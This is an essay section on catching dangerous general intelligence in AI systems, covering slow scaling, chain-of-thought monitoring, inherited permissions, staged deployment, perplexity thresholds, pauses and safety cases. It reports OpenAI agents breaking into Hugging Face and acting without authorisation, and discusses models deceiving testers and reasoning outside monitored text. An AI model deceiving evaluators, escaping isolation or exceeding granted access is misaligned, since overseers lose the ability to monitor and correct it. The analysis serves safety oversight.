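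### Raising resources a little at a time

The same critic asked why a general AI would have to be unmanageable, given that people have general intelligence and mostly can't take over the world. He argued that even if general intelligence brought a jump in ability, the jump might end below human level and be followed by ordinary growth. He suggested that once an AI is almost at human level, developers should increase its resources and privileges very slowly. A small increase would then produce at most a mildly superhuman system, which developers could distinguish from its predecessor through tests before going further.

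Ruthenis agreed that the idea was workable at its core but saw several complications. Even a mildly superhuman system might be able to kill everyone, so he would want to experiment only on one of average human ability or less. A more capable system would also be good at deceiving its testers. And the experiments could still miss the component, for the reasons he had already given. In his view, developers have to catch general intelligence before it has any visible symptoms, because once symptoms appear, it is probably already very dangerous.

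The critic wasn't convinced that mildly superhuman systems could defeat humanity, since there might not be enough computing power to run them in vast numbers. This doubt is reasonable if early general systems need a lot of computing power to run. He also recommended strengthening the world's defences against such systems so that researchers could study them more safely, and avoiding designs that let an AI reprogram itself while it works.

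It is unclear how slow "very slowly" would have to be. Suppose a company repeatedly increases an AI's computing power by 10% and tests it for a month after each increase. After a year, the AI would have about 3.1 times its original computing power. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing only a little faster than that, so the company would be only slightly slower than everyone else. A much more cautious schedule would put it far behind any competitor that didn't adopt one.

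Developers also directly control only some of a component's resources. They can add servers, copies and permissions one at a time and hold them fixed during a test, but further training can shift computation and authority within the network even if the hardware stays the same. In the weaker version of the delivery system, the general component could go from making 2% of decisions to making half of them without the firm granting any new permissions. Developers would therefore have to repeat their tests after each substantial round of training, as well as when they granted more access. In a strong start, even the first test would come after the component had gained its internal resources, though developers could still decide what access to give the system.

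### Agents that reason in words

Seth Herd, the commenter who expected generality to come gradually from language models with tools and memory, accepts much of Ruthenis's argument and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50%. He thinks such agents would eventually understand themselves and reconsider their values, so people might still have to get the agents' central value exactly right. But he also expects the agents to do much of their thinking in language people can read, which, along with slow progress, would give people a few attempts instead of one.

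Herd's expectation of gradual progress has been fairly accurate. Language models have become agents that use tools, and their measured abilities have risen quickly but without an obvious jump. He also saw it as an advantage that such agents could work without reinforcement learning, but developers have since adopted it. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for its results, so the model can learn to reach them through reasoning that never appears in the text.

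Models' written reasoning has proved only partly reliable as evidence of what they are doing. Models often leave out what influenced their answer, but they usually show their work when a problem is too hard to solve without it. This is encouraging for monitoring long and complicated plans. However, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay from 30 November 2026, reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. One possible reason is that stronger models can solve more problems without writing anything down.

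OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't seem to think that current methods will be enough. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that on 22 November he called on developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He gave a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning as an example of the progress needed. He also warned that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace work on monitoring.

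Developers can try to keep a model's written reasoning honest. In September, OpenAI recommended hiding that reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, a model could learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it went on to do.

Even perfectly honest text would help only if the general component did its thinking in that text. Herd's agents would think this way, because their generality comes from what they look up, write and store. If a weak general component formed inside the network and seldom affected the text, people could learn little about it by reading.

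### Authority that comes with the job

People can also create a strong start by giving a model a powerful position. When a company replaces one model with a better one, the new model can take over its predecessor's tools, passwords and running copies. The company granted these because of how the old model had performed, but the new one gets them on its first day, much as general intelligence might inherit a planner's authority inside a network. This can happen without a planner or a threshold, even if the models have improved only gradually.

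Suppose the delivery firm's system now runs in ten cities, where it can pay invoices and hire drivers. The supplier releases a new version that completes 75% of office tasks without help, up from 70%, and the firm installs it everywhere overnight. This looks like an ordinary upgrade on the tests, but if the new version is also the first that can work out how to influence people, it can start doing so in all ten cities the next morning.

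The rapid growth of AI coding at OpenAI and Anthropic shows that AI companies are giving agents more of this kind of work. The companies' figures don't include the number of agents or what they can do without approval. Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A newly general model in that role would start with control over some of the defences meant to contain it.

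In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained access to a limited set of data and several accounts, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

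The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. So the permissions a company grants don't fully determine what a capable agent can reach.

### Permissions, thresholds, pauses and safety cases

Companies can grant permissions in stages so that a new model doesn't automatically receive its predecessor's access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. A model first trains in an isolated environment with no live internet access, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outside customers get it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

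After a strong start, these stages might be the main protection left, because the model would be powerful but have few external resources. OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a good test against models of similar ability, but a model that had just become much more capable might find weaknesses the testers couldn't. People can miss weaknesses too. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found several in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that affected monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

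If general intelligence started weak, reviewers would probably find each version of the system much like the last and approve it. The system could then collect permissions for years before its general component took control. To prevent this, a company would have to reconsider existing permissions after each major round of training.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. METR's time horizons have recently doubled in about that time, so the delay would be substantial. It would help most after a strong start, because there would be a visibly powerful new system to examine. A weak component could go unnoticed during the wait and grow in the next training run.

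Capability thresholds are levels of ability at which a company has to add safeguards or stop. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks from a model that reaches the High level before deploying it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. If general intelligence were already powerful when it first appeared in training, only the Critical level could help, and only if OpenAI tested the model often enough to notice that it had crossed that threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies include timetables for such tests and conditions for halting development. These rules can go out of date quickly. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its rules outdated and was rewriting them.

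OpenAI now proposes thresholds based on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Suppose a weak general component raises p from 0.1 to 0.5 for 1% of tokens and changes nothing else. Perplexity falls by only about 1.6%, even if those tokens determine what the system does.

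Diario TI reports that Pachocki acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Missing those improvements is serious if there is an overhang, since reasoning training is one way to release unused skill. A system could become much more capable while its perplexity stayed below the threshold. OpenAI also suggests requiring companies to show that they can monitor their models before passing the first threshold. This is closer to what a weak start requires, but the proposal doesn't specify where that threshold should be or who would check.

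Pausing training stops a component from gaining internal resources, but it doesn't restrict agents already at work unless the company also withdraws their permissions. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It used the pause to test its isolation, found and fixed previously unknown flaws, and resumed training on 1 October. This response partly supports the hope, expressed by a commenter on Ruthenis's post in 2023, that near misses would persuade the leading companies to take more precautions before an AI could deceive them successfully.

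A pause that starts only after an incident could come too late in both scenarios. After a strong start, the first incident might be too serious to correct. After a weak start, there might be no incident until the component was already powerful. Companies can avoid this problem by planning pauses in advance. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. The delay still has to produce useful knowledge, and six weeks is a short time to build a tool that could recognise a general component.

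Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to reinforcement learning, so that developers would have to argue that a training run is safe. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to the Indian Express. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines don't cover deployment, though OpenAI's November post lists safety cases among the processes it has since introduced.

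A safety case suits a strong start because developers have to make the argument before the component exists, but their evidence comes from weaker models. If a planner became general during the training run, developers couldn't rely on the last model's good behavior to argue that the next one will behave well. An argument that the model couldn't escape even if it tried depends less on what forms inside the network, but developers still have to estimate how capable the model might become.

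For a weak start, a safety case would be useful mainly if it required developers to explain how they would recognise a general component and how they would know if training had given it more authority. They could give only a partial answer with current tools, and a regulator or outside reviewer would have to decide whether that was enough for training to continue.
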